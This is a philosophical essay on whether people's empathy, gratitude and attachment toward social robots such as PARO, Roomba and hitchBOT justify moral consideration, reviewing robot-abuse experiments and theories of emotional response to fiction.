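# Empathy, gratitude and love for social robots, and whether they justify moral consideration

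## Feelings for social robots and the question of moral consideration

A social robot is a robot that people interact with as if it were a social partner, whether or not its makers designed it for that. Schools and care homes use such robots, and some people keep one at home. They make up a fast-growing sector of the tech industry, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026). People often respond to them with feelings they otherwise have for humans and animals. They wince when someone kicks a robot, thank a robot that helps them, and mourn a robot they have lived with. Some philosophers think such feelings give people a reason to grant robots moral consideration, perhaps even rights. Others accept that these feelings are natural, and even useful, but deny that people therefore owe robots anything.

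PARO, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal, is one of two machines that come up often in this literature. Care staff use it mainly with elderly people, especially those with dementia. It has touch and audio sensors that let it react to stroking, holding and speech, and it adjusts its behaviour to the people who handle it. In *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, the philosopher Paula Sweeney (2021) cites a review of PARO's use in care settings, which found that patients and caregivers were less stressed and that patients were more relaxed, motivated and sociable. PARO's designers wanted people to grow fond of it, because that fondness is a large part of how it works.

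The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that drives itself around a room and steers around obstacles such as chair legs, was not designed to evoke feelings. It has no face and does not communicate, and Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, liken its looks to a hockey puck or a beetle. Even so, some owners name it, chat to it and feel distressed when it gets stuck in a corner. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, attributes this to its autonomous and hard-to-predict movement.

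Whether a Roomba is a social robot depends on the definition. Nyholm and colleagues reserve the term for robots designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways, which includes PARO but excludes the Roomba. Sweeney counts any robot that people treat socially. This second definition suits a question about feelings better, because an owner's pity for a stuck vacuum cleaner needs explaining whatever the manufacturer intended, but its boundary is vague. Sweeney accepts this and adds that the vagueness would start to matter if lawmakers gave social robots rights.

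### Three kinds of feeling

In a hypothetical case, a widower lives with a robot dog that reminds him twice a day to take his medicine. When a visitor kicks the dog, it yelps and the widower winces. He thanks it for its reminders, and he means it. A few years later it breaks for good. The manufacturer offers him a new one of the same model, but he turns it down and keeps the broken one on a shelf.

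The wince is a case of empathy, which here means feeling with or for another in response to what it seems to be going through. The appearance alone is enough to trigger it. The widower reacts to the dog as a character that hates rough treatment, much as a reader reacts to a character in a novel.

His thanks are an example of a second kind of feeling, the trust and gratitude that people have towards a robot that assists them. Trust involves more than reliance, which is just counting on something to work, because a person who trusts somebody is also ready to feel betrayed. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is only annoyed when it fails.

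The broken robot dog stays on the shelf because its owner is attached to it. Wonderly (2016), in *On Being Attached*, describes one form of attachment as a felt need for a particular, irreplaceable thing, without which the person feels less secure and less capable. For example, a two-year-old takes a red blanket everywhere and rejects a nearly identical one when his mother offers it. Psychologists have mostly used the term for bonds between people, especially between infants and their caregivers. Wonderly extends it to objects and to activities such as running, and it can easily be applied to robots.

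Love is harder to classify. Wonderly contrasts attachment, which is largely about the attached person's own security, with caring, and notes that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt treats love as a form of caring. Attachment and caring don't always occur together. A woman may stay attached to an abusive spouse and feel worse without him, although he only harms her. If love includes concern for how things go for the beloved, it requires more of its object than attachment does, since nothing may go well or badly for a robot that feels nothing. A widower who feels lost without his robot dog is attached to it. If he worries that it is lonely on the shelf, he is closer to love, but he is again responding to the creature he imagined when he winced.

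An object to which someone is attached in this way usually has sentimental value, the value a thing has for a person because of its history with them or with people they love. "Sentimental" is not a criticism here. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on work about how people respond to fictional characters to argue that people's feelings for robot pets do not involve sentimentality.

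The widower's empathy, gratitude and love can vary independently, though much of the literature groups such feelings together as "emotional attachment to robots". He is still attached to the broken dog, even though it no longer yelps or gives him reminders. He might be grateful to a plain talking pill dispenser that did nothing to make him wince. And he would probably wince if somebody kicked a stranger's robot dog, though that dog had never helped him.

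Sweeney's 2021 paper distinguishes empathy from emotional attachment. Sweeney observes that people are attached to wedding rings, bicycles and houseplants, and feel sad when these are damaged, but empathise only with social robots. This seems right but incomplete. The distinction is between things to which people attribute an inner life and things to which they do not, so a child's teddy bear belongs with the robots. Sweeney's own account of robots relies on comparing them to a teddy. Sweeney also grants that the two feelings overlap when people own the robot, because they have put time into it as well as empathising with it, and so considers only an onlooker who has no such history with the robot.

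The 2022 paper discusses trust separately, as does a chapter of Sweeney's book *Social Robots* (2023). Grouping the three kinds together, with gratitude next to trust, is a way to organize these distinctions, not a theory of Sweeney's.

### Moral consideration, duties and rights

Giving an entity moral consideration means counting its own interests or standing as a reason when deciding how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains the closely related concept of moral status in terms of mattering for one's own sake. For example, an animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. A moral patient is an entity that one can wrong.

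Philosophers explain this "own sake" in two main ways. For utilitarians, an entity counts when its welfare is included in the sum that determines which action is best. Non-utilitarians think that there are reasons to act for the entity's sake that come before that sum and may conflict with it, and that someone who ignores those reasons without justification wrongs the entity. If welfare consists of pleasure and pain, a robot that feels neither adds nothing to the utilitarian sum, so any case for giving it moral consideration for its own sake has to be non-utilitarian.

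A direct duty is one that people owe to the entity itself. An indirect duty concerns the entity, but people owe it to someone else, such as its owner or society at large. An indirect duty is enough to explain why the visitor who kicked the robot dog did something wrong, since the dog belongs to the widower and the widower is upset. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whose view Nyholm and colleagues report, holds that people have only indirect duties concerning robots. On his view, someone who mistreats a robot may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot itself, just as no one can wrong a pencil or a toaster.

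Kant's remarks on animals are the classic model for indirect duties. He thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might create habits that lead them to mistreat humans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a reason may be a good reason to treat a being as if it had moral status. But it does not give the being that status, because the reason concerns the good of others.

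Some writers use "moral status" and "moral consideration" more loosely. PhilPapers' *moral status of animals* says that having moral status commonly means being the object of duties "direct or indirect", and some writers on robots speak of "indirect moral consideration". On that usage a rented car would qualify, because the driver has a duty to the hire company not to wreck it. The narrower usage keeps the focus on the interesting question of whether anyone owes anything to the robot.

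A right is a claim on how others behave, and a legal right is one that courts will enforce. Rights are a poor guide to moral status. The Stanford entry gives the example of a child, who has a right not to be killed by her parent that comes from their relationship, in addition to the right that comes from her moral status. Legal protection is an even poorer guide. Heritage law protects old buildings, but nobody thinks a demolition crew wrongs the building. A being can also matter morally without having rights, since a utilitarian can weigh an animal's pain without granting the animal any rights.

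Arguments about robots often fail to distinguish moral consideration from rights. Sweeney warns that if PARO had the rights of a living thing, someone would have to check that nobody was abusing it, which would add a burden to using a device whose whole appeal is that it comforts people who cannot look after a living thing. This is a fair objection to giving PARO legal rights, but it leaves open whether anyone could wrong PARO, which Sweeney tries to settle on other grounds.

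### The argument from feeling to consideration

With these terms in place, the argument that connects people's feelings to the treatment of robots is short:

1. People feel F towards a robot.
2. F has moral significance.
3. So the robot deserves moral consideration.

F stands for any of the feelings above, whether the wince, the thanks or the attachment. The first step needs little defence, and Sweeney regards it as beyond dispute that people can react to robots with strong emotion. The second step is the problem. Sweeney complains that people who argue from feelings to moral status usually take it for granted. Even if an owner's pity for a Roomba stuck under the sofa feels very like her pity for a gerbil trapped in its running tube, it does not follow that the two feelings carry the same moral weight.

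How people see robots is also a separate question from what they owe them. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, distinguishes whether a robot can be a moral patient, which depends on its properties and abilities; whether people should treat it as one, which is an ethical question; and whether they perceive it as one. Feelings towards robots are, in the first place, facts about perception. Step 2 has to connect these facts to the ethical question, and it could do so in any of three ways.

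It could mean that the feeling is evidence that the robot has some morally relevant property. Feelings can be evidence in other cases. A man who winces when a living dog yelps has noticed a sign that it is in pain, and its pain matters morally whether or not he winces. As Sweeney describes it, the philosopher Sven Nyholm's 2020 book comes close to this reading. It suggests that people's emotional responses could be evidence that a robot appears to them to have humanity, and that they should value that appearance because they value humanity itself. But a robot could appear to have humanity without having it.

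How good this evidence is depends on what robots are like inside. The working assumption from here on is that the robot feels nothing, so the widower's dog has no pain when it is kicked and no pleasure when he thanks it. According to Nyholm and colleagues, most writers who discuss the question doubt that current robots are sentient, although some think that conscious robots are possible. If the robot feels nothing, its wince is misleading as evidence of pain. But feelings for a robot can still be evidence of other properties, since the dog did remind the widower to take his medicine and did share his house for years. Whether such properties could make anything a moral patient, rather than just useful or precious, is a separate question for each feeling.

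On a second reading, moral standing comes from F itself or from the relationship that F is part of. This is the relational account, in which an entity's moral standing depends on how people relate to it and not on its inner properties. Its best-known defenders for robots are the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Coeckelbergh suggests that people can stay agnostic about what goes on inside a robot and look at the interaction instead. The account makes no claim about what the robot feels, so assuming that the robot feels nothing does not refute it.

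The relational reading has a different weakness. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) objects that people are often mistaken in how they relate morally to others, and that social AI makes such mistakes more likely because its makers design it to evoke moral responses. If so, defenders of the account need another way to distinguish relationships that confer standing from those that only seem to. The point about design applies more strongly to PARO than to the Roomba, whose owners began treating it as a pet on their own initiative, but the general point about error applies to both.

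The last reading is that ignoring F harms people. Someone who gets used to kicking robot dogs might become more callous towards living ones, or towards humans, and the widower suffers when he sees his own dog treated this way. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, finds that some authors favour moral consideration for artificial entities for the entities' own sake, while others favour it because they expect it to benefit society, particularly people's moral character. Some authors oppose it because they expect it to harm society.

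The review counts Anne Gerdes among the opponents, while Sweeney groups her with Kate Darling as someone who thinks it could be morally problematic to permit harm to social robots. Both can be right. A person can object to cruelty to robots because of what it does to people, and object to treating robots as members of the moral community for much the same reason. But this means the harm reading cannot establish step 3 as it stands. If the reason not to kick a robot dog is what kicking it does to people, the duty is indirect, and the conclusion should say that people ought to treat the robot with some care for people's sake.

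### Four questions to ask of each feeling

Whether any version of the argument works may depend on which feeling F is, so each feeling needs its own examination. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What sets the feeling off?
2. What is it directed at?
3. When is it fitting?
4. What duty would follow, and to whom?

The first two questions can have different answers. The widower winces when the dog yelps, but he may be empathising with something other than the machine. Schmetkamp (2020) compares robots with fictional characters and concludes that people can empathise with robots, because people ascribe to a robot something like its own point of view. Sweeney's fictional dualism goes further and separates the mechanical object from a character that the user imagines and projects onto it. On this view, the user empathises with the character. The object of gratitude is also unclear. The widower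 says "thank you" to the dog, but he might be grateful to the engineers or to a daughter who bought it for him, or simply glad that he did not miss a dose. Only his attachment has an obvious object, which is this particular dog rather than any other of the same model.

The third question uses "fitting" as a technical term. An emotion is fitting when its object has the features that the emotion presents it as having. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so it fits a charging bull but not a moth. Howard and Rowland, in *Fittingness*, describe a fitting response as one that its object merits or is worthy of. They also describe a distinction that the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson draw between an emotion's shape and its size. An emotion has the right shape if its object has the relevant quality at all, and the right size if its intensity is proportionate to how much of that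 quality the object has. For example, some sadness over a broken robot might have the right shape, while ten years of mourning might still be the wrong size.

An emotion can be useful without being fitting. Howard and Rowland repeat a well-known example in which a demon threatens to kill you unless you value a saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to value the mud, but it does not make the mud any more worthy of being valued. Similarly, patients are calmer when they feel affection for the robot seal PARO, which is a reason to encourage the affection but does not show that PARO merits it.

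Whether an emotion fits its object is also different from whether it is morally proper, and Yao (2023) cites D'Arms and Jacobson's warning to moral philosophers not to confuse the two. A joke at a funeral can be funny, so amusement fits it, even though laughing would be wrong. Similarly, the widower's feelings could be entirely innocent and still not fit a machine.

Even a fitting emotion may leave the fourth question open. Awe may fit a mountain even if nobody owes the mountain anything, so showing that a feeling fits a robot does not show that the robot is a moral patient. An emotion that does not fit can still give other people duties. If a kick cannot hurt the robot dog, the widower's wince rests on a mistake, but the visitor still owes it to the widower not to kick the dog in front of him.

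## Experiments on empathy with robots

Since the mid-2000s, researchers have tested how people react when robots are mistreated. They have shown people videos of robot abuse, handed them mallets to hit robots with, and recorded their brain activity while they looked at a knife cutting a robot's finger. The results leave little doubt that people react, but it is less certain that the reaction is empathy. Someone who hates to see a robot smashed may feel for the robot, or may hate to see a good machine wasted.

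### Robot abuse on video and beliefs about a robot's mind

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, recruited 201 people online and showed each of them one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs of a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot, which keeps falling over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid robot made by the company Unitree. Software counted angry facial expressions through each viewer's webcam. Straight afterwards, viewers rated their own anger and guilt and wrote down what they thought.

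Average anger ratings were 4.19 for the two-legged robot, 4.12 for the humanoid and 3.04 for the spider. Guilt ratings followed the same order (3.46, 3.15 and 2.70), although the difference between the humanoid and the spider was not statistically significant. Viewers rarely made angry faces, but they did so most often in response to the two-legged robot. They also rated it the eeriest on average. The "uncanny valley" hypothesis holds that almost-human machines repel people, but viewers' unease evidently did not stop them from getting angry about how the robot was treated.

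Yang and colleagues conclude that human-likeness drives these protective responses, but the study's design makes that hard to establish. The videos differ in the type of abuse as well as the type of robot, and viewers rated the two-legged robot and the humanoid about equally human. The paper also describes the Unitree robot as humanoid in one place and as four-legged and animal-like in another. No participants watched a video of a human, an animal or an ordinary object getting the same treatment.

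Anger and guilt are imperfect signs of empathy, since a person can be furious at vandals who smash a bus shelter without feeling anything for the shelter. The written answers are better evidence. Some people who saw the spider video objected that it was wasteful to destroy property. Others felt sad for the spider but called their reaction irrational, so at least some viewers felt for the robot while believing that it felt nothing. One person who saw the two-legged robot fall imagined a small child being bullied.

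Beliefs about a machine's mind still affect how people respond to it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people. Participants read a description of an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did, while autonomy increased the perceived threat from AI more than sentience did.

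Pauketat and colleagues measured moral consideration as an attitude towards AI in general, and nobody harmed a machine in these experiments. The result therefore concerns what people think they owe to machines, rather than how they react to seeing one harmed. It does suggest that the spider's viewers would have given it more moral consideration if they had thought it could feel.

### Earlier demonstrations and brain measurements

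The best-known case is a workshop that Kate Darling and Hannes Gassert ran at the LIFT13 conference in Geneva. They gave groups Pleos, robotic dinosaurs about the size of a small cat, to play with. Then they asked the groups to tie up, strike and "kill" them. In Darling's account, which Sweeney quotes, many participants refused and some shielded their Pleo from other members of the group. One woman took out her Pleo's battery and sheepishly admitted that she had wanted to spare it the pain. The organisers persuaded the groups to destroy only one Pleo.

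This was a demonstration without controls. Darling and Gassert did not ask other groups to smash an ordinary toy, and people who refused did so in front of others, who may have influenced them. Sweeney adds that the word "kill" already presents the Pleo as something alive. But the participants knew that the organisers had bought the robots to be destroyed, so it is very unlikely that they refused because of the price.

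In a much-repeated anecdote, the US military tested a robot with an insect-like body that searched for landmines. It lost a leg whenever it set off a mine, then carried on with the legs it had left. According to a 2007 article by the journalist Joel Garreau, the colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it because he could not bear to watch the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg. This is a reporter's account of one man's reaction, and it shows only that such a reaction is possible, even in somebody with a professional reason to let the test continue.

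Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, while people watched friendly and violent treatment of a human and a dinosaur robot, with an inanimate object as a control. Later papers summarise this work differently. The review *Can You Activate Me?* reports no difference between human and robot victims in areas linked to emotional resonance. *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (Suzuki, Galli and colleagues, 2015) reports that the right limbic system, a region involved in emotion, was more active when the victim was human. Both could be true if the responses overlapped in most places and differed in a few. But overlap is weak evidence of empathy, since the same region can respond to many kinds of upsetting scene.

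Suzuki and colleagues used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp and shows when a response occurs. Fifteen students looked at photographs of human and robot hands. In some, a knife cut a finger, and in others the knife was a short distance away. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the painful pictures produced a larger response than the harmless ones for both kinds of hand. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, only the human hands showed this effect, but the difference in the effect between human and robot hands was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

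Suzuki and colleagues interpret the later response as empathy with the robot. However, its size did not correlate with participants' scores on empathy questionnaires, although a sample of 15 could easily miss a moderate correlation. The robot hand had the same basic shape as a human hand, which also complicates their interpretation. Suzuki and colleagues suggest trying a robot hand without fingers. A picture of a knife cutting a rubber glove would also have been a useful comparison.

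In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 students pictures of ten human and ten robot faces, some edited to show a needle pricking the skin or casing. The students rated how much pain each face felt while sensors measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain. They gave human faces higher pain ratings overall, but the needle raised the ratings by about the same amount for humans and robots.

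Prefrontal activity did not differ between human and robot faces, or between faces with and without a needle. If the method could not detect a response to a needle in a human face, its failure to find a difference between humans and robots is very weak evidence that people empathize equally with both.

### The destruction of hitchBOT

hitchBOT was a child-sized robot with a plastic bin for a body and pool noodles for limbs. It could talk but not walk, and it travelled by asking strangers for lifts. It crossed Canada in 26 days in 2014. In August 2015, two weeks into a trip across the United States, vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia.

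Fraser, Zeller and colleagues (2019), in *How do we feel when a robot dies?*, counted emotion words in 63,632 tweets from before and after the attack on hitchBOT. Anger words became 4.7 times as frequent, disgust words 3.8 times and sadness words 3.6 times. "Murder" appeared 413 times. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, opened a debate by asking whether robots should have limited protection modelled on animal abuse laws. Fraser and colleagues think data like theirs could inform that debate.

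Word counts don't account for sarcasm or negation, and they don't show whether an angry word was about the robot, the vandals or Philadelphia. The most common strongly negative word was "destroyed", which anyone reporting the news would have used, so some of the increase probably reflects the topic rather than how people felt.

In individual tweets, some people mourned hitchBOT purely as a science experiment, while one person described it as smug, called it "he" and said that it deserved to die. So people can give a robot a personality or mind its destruction without doing both. Fraser and colleagues compare this with a 2003 study of 3,119 forum posts about AIBO, a robot dog. Most of the posters described AIBO as lifelike or as having mental states, but only 12% expressed the view that it had moral standing, such as a right not to be mistreated.

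### What makes the reaction stronger

Movement alone can change how people see a robot being switched off. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws beside an industrial robot arm that moved as if it were following their work. After about two minutes, the experimenter asked each student to switch the arm off. For half of them, the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, as such arms normally do. For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up before the power went off. Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with three of the 20 who saw it fold.

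The robot and the button were the same for everyone, so the difference must come from the movement. This difference need not reflect empathy, because a collapsing arm also looks broken, and some students may have worried that they had damaged it. Only 11 of the 20 who saw the collapse mentioned a negative feeling about it, and some people apparently described a death without being much upset by it.

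Signs of pain also affect how people respond to robots. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University, who asked people to shake a robot hard. They felt guiltier if the robot cried or made sad eyes. Given a choice between shaking the robot and doing a boring task, most were happy to shake a silent robot, but they chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds. The shaking was equally rough either way, so this result is difficult to explain as concern for the machine's condition. People may partly have been avoiding an unpleasant noise. Repeating the experiment with a robot that sounds an equally unpleasant alarm would help to settle that.

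A name and a backstory can change how people treat a robot, even when the robot behaves the same. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to strike a small robotic bug, and Fraser and colleagues report that people hesitated longer if the bug came with a name and a personified story. Riddoch and Cross (2021) report in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* that people who scored high on empathic concern also hesitated longer. This is some of the better evidence for empathy, since a name does not make a robot more expensive. But a name and a backstory may also suggest that somebody is fond of the robot, and people may hesitate for that person's sake.

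People also seem to show more concern for robots they think are intelligent. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) had people interact with a "smart" or a "stupid" robot and then destroy it with a hammer. According to Oberlender and Erel's summary, people who destroyed the smart robot felt guilt and shame. In a separate experiment, people were slower to switch off a robot that was intelligent and agreeable. This may be because an intelligent robot seems to have more of a mind, but it also looks more expensive.

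### What hesitation measures

In many of these experiments, researchers treat hesitation as a sign of empathy. Riddoch and Cross tested this assumption by asking people why they had hesitated. Their 65 participants, aged 18 to 83, spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, which performed a few mimes and helped them write a shopping list. An experimenter then handed each person a metal mallet, explained that the robot would break safely and be easy to repair, and asked them to hit it hard on the head once. As soon as participants stood up to do it, the experimenter stopped and interviewed them. Only three refused. Most of the others hesitated for less than 25 seconds.

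People gave many reasons for hesitating or for not wanting to hit Pepper, and most of these have little to do with empathy:

| What participants mentioned | Number out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Pepper as a social presence, or as having a gender, emotions or pain | 33 |
| A general dislike of destroying property | 30 |
| Needing time to process the instruction | 30 |
| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| Hitting it as wasteful or unnecessary | 19 |
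| Surprise at the mallet | 18 |
| A feeling of connection with Pepper | 16 |
| Worry about how Pepper might react | 13 |

Participants could mention several of these, so the numbers do not measure how much each one contributed to the hesitation, but they show that a long pause by itself is poor evidence of empathy. Some participants also inferred from Pepper's fine movements and seemingly intelligent answers that it was expensive, which is the same complication as in Bartneck's comparison of smart and stupid robots.

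Two of the interviews illustrate the competing explanations. One participant would have been just as unhappy about smashing a toaster, because product designers had worked hard to make it. Another was relieved not to have to hit Pepper, then wondered why it had been so difficult if Pepper was only a robot, since smashing a computer would not be. Aversion to destruction explains the first participant's reluctance but not the second's.

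These are people's own accounts of their motives, and one researcher did most of the coding. Even so, 33 people saw Pepper as social or able to feel, while 16 felt connected to it, which is a good reason to distinguish empathy from attachment.

### Do any of the designs separate empathy from its rivals?

Some experiments come close to ruling out aversion to destruction as an explanation for people's reactions. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues added an ordinary object as a comparison. Mattiassi and colleagues went further and compared people's reactions to mistreated humans, animals, robots and objects. In an experiment by Wieringa and colleagues (2023), which Oberlender and Erel describe, people felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an object that did not respond to them. These comparisons are imperfect because a robot usually differs from the object in price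 and complexity as well as in seeming to have feelings.

A better experiment uses the same robot and changes only its cries or its story. Wieringa's experiment with a crying robot and Darling's with a named bug both do this. Together, their results make it unlikely that aversion to destruction fully explains people's reactions, but they don't show how much of the reaction it accounts for.

Attachment to one's own robot is easier to rule out. The people who watched the abuse videos had never met the robots, so they cannot have been grieving for a companion. Fraser and colleagues value the hitchBOT data because ownership plays no part in it. But hitchBOT had more than 35,000 followers on Twitter, and people can become attached to a robot they do not own by following its travels. None of these experiments compares owners with strangers, so they also leave open how empathy and attachment combine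 in somebody like the widower, who feels both.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how long the distress lasts. Suzuki and colleagues measured it within 650 milliseconds, and the fMRI and needle studies recorded brain activity while people looked at the scenes. Darling and Gassert observed their participants during the workshop. Yang and colleagues, Riddoch and Cross, and Oberlender and Erel questioned people straight after the event, and Oberlender and Erel note that their participants had no chance to regulate their emotions. Popular Science gives no interval for Wieringa's experiments. The hitchBOT tweets extend to three and a half months after the attack, but Fraser and colleagues pooled them, so their figures cannot show whether the anger faded. Counting the tweets by week would help a little, although people may stop tweeting about old news even if they are still angry.

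### A design that crosses ownership with backstory

A better experiment would vary ownership and backstory independently. Half the participants would get a small robot to keep and live with it for a month. The other half would meet an identical robot that belonged to the laboratory. Within each half, some people would be given the robot's name and a story about what it likes and fears, and the rest would be given an equally long technical description. Everyone would then watch a convincing video of someone smashing the robot with a hammer. The researchers would promise beforehand to replace any damaged robot with an identical one, so that owners would not be upset about money. At the end, they would show everyone the undamaged robot.

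Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If people empathise with a character, the story should increase distress among strangers as well as owners. If they are attached to a particular robot, owners should be more distressed than strangers even when given only the technical description, and many owners should turn down the replacement. If they just dislike destruction, all four groups should be about equally upset, and just as upset by a similar video of an equally expensive coffee machine.

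The four groups also make it possible to test whether the story works differently for owners. Let $D$ be average distress, with $O$ for owners, $L$ for people who met the laboratory's robot, $S$ for the story and $T$ for the technical description. The quantity of interest is

$$I = (D_{OS} - D_{OT}) - (D_{LS} - D_{LT}).$$

If $I$ is close to zero, the story adds about as much distress for owners as for strangers, as expected if the effects of empathy and attachment add up. If $I$ is clearly positive, the story affects owners more, perhaps because it deepens their attachment or because a month at home makes the character more vivid. It would help to decide between these two explanations if we knew whether owners given the story are also more likely to refuse a replacement.

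The main weakness is that owners will invent their own characters. People name their Roombas without encouragement, so after a month many owners in the technical group would probably have a story too, which would lower $I$. The researchers would therefore have to ask all participants what they imagine the robot to be like. They should also repeat the distress questions after a week and after a month, since some philosophers hold that distress at fiction fades, while grief for a robot might last.

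## Feeling for a robot as a response to fiction

Some people who watched a spider-like robot lose its legs felt sad for it while believing it felt nothing. Readers of novels similarly pity Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train, although they know Tolstoy made her up. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this pity makes sense, and some now use the same ideas to explain feelings for robots. If the comparison holds, people can pity a machine without being confused about what it is. Sweeney thinks the comparison also explains why their pity gives them no moral obligation to the machine.

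### The paradox of fiction

The problem is that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. People pity someone only if they believe that this person exists and is suffering.
2. Readers do not believe that Anna Karenina exists.
3. Readers pity Anna Karenina.

The philosopher Colin Radford raised the problem in *How can we be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975). In one of his examples, a man tells a harrowing story about his sister, then admits that he has no sister, and his listener stops feeling sorry for her. Pity for real people seems to depend on belief, yet readers pity Anna without believing that she exists. Radford concluded that they really do pity her and that this is inconsistent, however natural it may be. If he is right, people can feel pity without such belief, but they need it for their pity to be rational.

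Peter Lamarque, in *How can we fear and pity fictions?* (1981), rejected the first claim. He held that a thought can move people whether or not they believe it. For example, someone behind a solid railing on a high balcony may feel afraid when she imagines falling, even though she knows she is safe. Likewise, readers who pity the fictional Anna Karenina are responding to real thoughts that Tolstoy's sentences put into their heads.

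Kendall Walton, in *Fearing Fictions* (1978), denied the third claim, at least if we take it literally. He described a man called Charles who watches a horror film in which a green slime heads towards the camera. Charles's heart pounds, but he doesn't run away or warn anybody. Walton compared him to a child who runs screaming from a father pretending to be a monster, then comes back for more. Walton thought Charles was playing a similar game of make-believe, with the film as a prop. In the game, it is true that Charles fears the slime, but he actually has only "quasi-fear", a state that feels much like fear.

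The puzzle changes slightly for robots, because a robot exists. The widower can see his robot dog, but he doesn't believe that a kick hurts it. Kusano (草野), in *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ* (roughly, "An approach to social robot ethics from the theory of fiction"), turns the paradox into a trilemma about emotions towards social robots. For the widower, such a trilemma would be that people pity only what they believe is suffering, that he doesn't believe his dog is suffering, and that he pities it anyway.

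If Radford is right, the widower's pity is real but inconsistent, and it would be odd to base a duty on it. If Lamarque is right, he is responding to the thought of a dog in pain, prompted by the yelp. His pity is then not irrational, but its object is a thought, which kicking the robot cannot injure. On Walton's view he pities the dog only within a game, so the argument from feeling to moral consideration fails at its first premise, that people really have the feeling. None of these views implies that anyone can wrong the robot dog.

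Walton's answer seems the least natural of the three for robots. Kusano argues that it misdescribes people's responses to robots, against an earlier Japanese paper that adopted it. One reason for doubt is that someone who winces at seeing a robot kicked in the street has not agreed to take part in make-believe, whereas Charles chose to watch a film.

### How fictional dualism works

Sweeney's fictional dualism is closest to Lamarque's answer, since Sweeney accepts that the emotion is real but argues that it is about something other than the machine. Sweeney starts from the robot's design and behaviour, which suggest a character. A Roomba suggests one only through its movement, while PARO also does so through its looks, sounds and the feel of its fur.

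The user then fills in the rest. Sweeney compares this with two familiar activities. Readers and film audiences are fairly passive, because an author or screenwriter has laid out the character for them. A child playing with a teddy bear is active, because she invents all its thoughts and moods, though its appearance may guide her a little. A robot's user is somewhere in between, since the makers provide a base and the user invents the robot's aims and feelings. Sweeney thinks this mixture is new to most adults, which may be why they find their own reactions puzzling.

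Once a user has imagined a character for the robot, she stops noticing that it is separate from the machine. An owner talks to her Roomba because the Roomba she imagines would enjoy a chat. She pities it when it is stuck under the sofa because the imagined Roomba wants to get out. Sweeney says that people can, with some effort, separate the two again by reminding themselves that the machine has no feelings. When somebody kicks a robot, onlookers feel mainly for the character, though Sweeney allows that some of their distress is about the object, because people dislike needless destruction.

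This is a plausible description of a Roomba owner who has named her vacuum cleaner and talked to it for a year, but it works less well for quick reactions. The brain response that Suzuki and colleagues measured came within 650 milliseconds, which is too little time to invent much of a character. Either the overlay can be extremely thin, perhaps no more than "something that this hurts", or some empathy comes before any character. Kerruish (2016) suggests a way to defend the thin version in *Perception, Imagination and Affect in Human–Robot Relationships*, arguing that a robot's expressive features stir feelings by engaging the "embodied imagination", and using PARO as an example. If imagination can work through touch and movement, people can have an overlay without telling themselves a story.

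A second difficulty is deciding when the feeling is fitting. To pity someone is to see them as suffering. Anna does suffer in Tolstoy's novel, so a reader who pities her has understood the book, and a reader who finds her death hilarious has probably missed something. But if the widower makes up his dog's feelings himself, his pity fits the character whenever he decides that the character is in pain. Pity that can be made fitting this easily gives us no information about the machine.

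### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, give a rival account, in which users are less free to make things up. They ask why people chat to robots as if they were humans or pets, even though they know that robots are machines. They argue that people see a social robot as a depiction, like a statue, a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. When a robot's finger breaks off, someone may be sad because the character is in pain or because the machine needs repairing.

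They divide every depiction into three scenes. For Michelangelo's *David*, the base scene is a piece of marble about five metres tall in a gallery in Florence. The depiction proper is the features of the marble that represent something, such as its overall shape but not its pigeon droppings. The scene depicted is the biblical David getting ready to fight Goliath. The parts correspond, so a lump of marble is also a sculpted hand, which represents David's hand. They analyse Honda's humanoid robot Asimo the same way, as a machine of metal and plastic, a prop with the shape of a person, and a character who likes to kick footballs.

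A novel or film takes its audience into another world, where they can only watch. A robot brings its character into the room, where the character can do real things. If Asimo kicks a ball to someone, both the ball and the kick are real. Clark and Fischer group dolls and hand puppets with robots.

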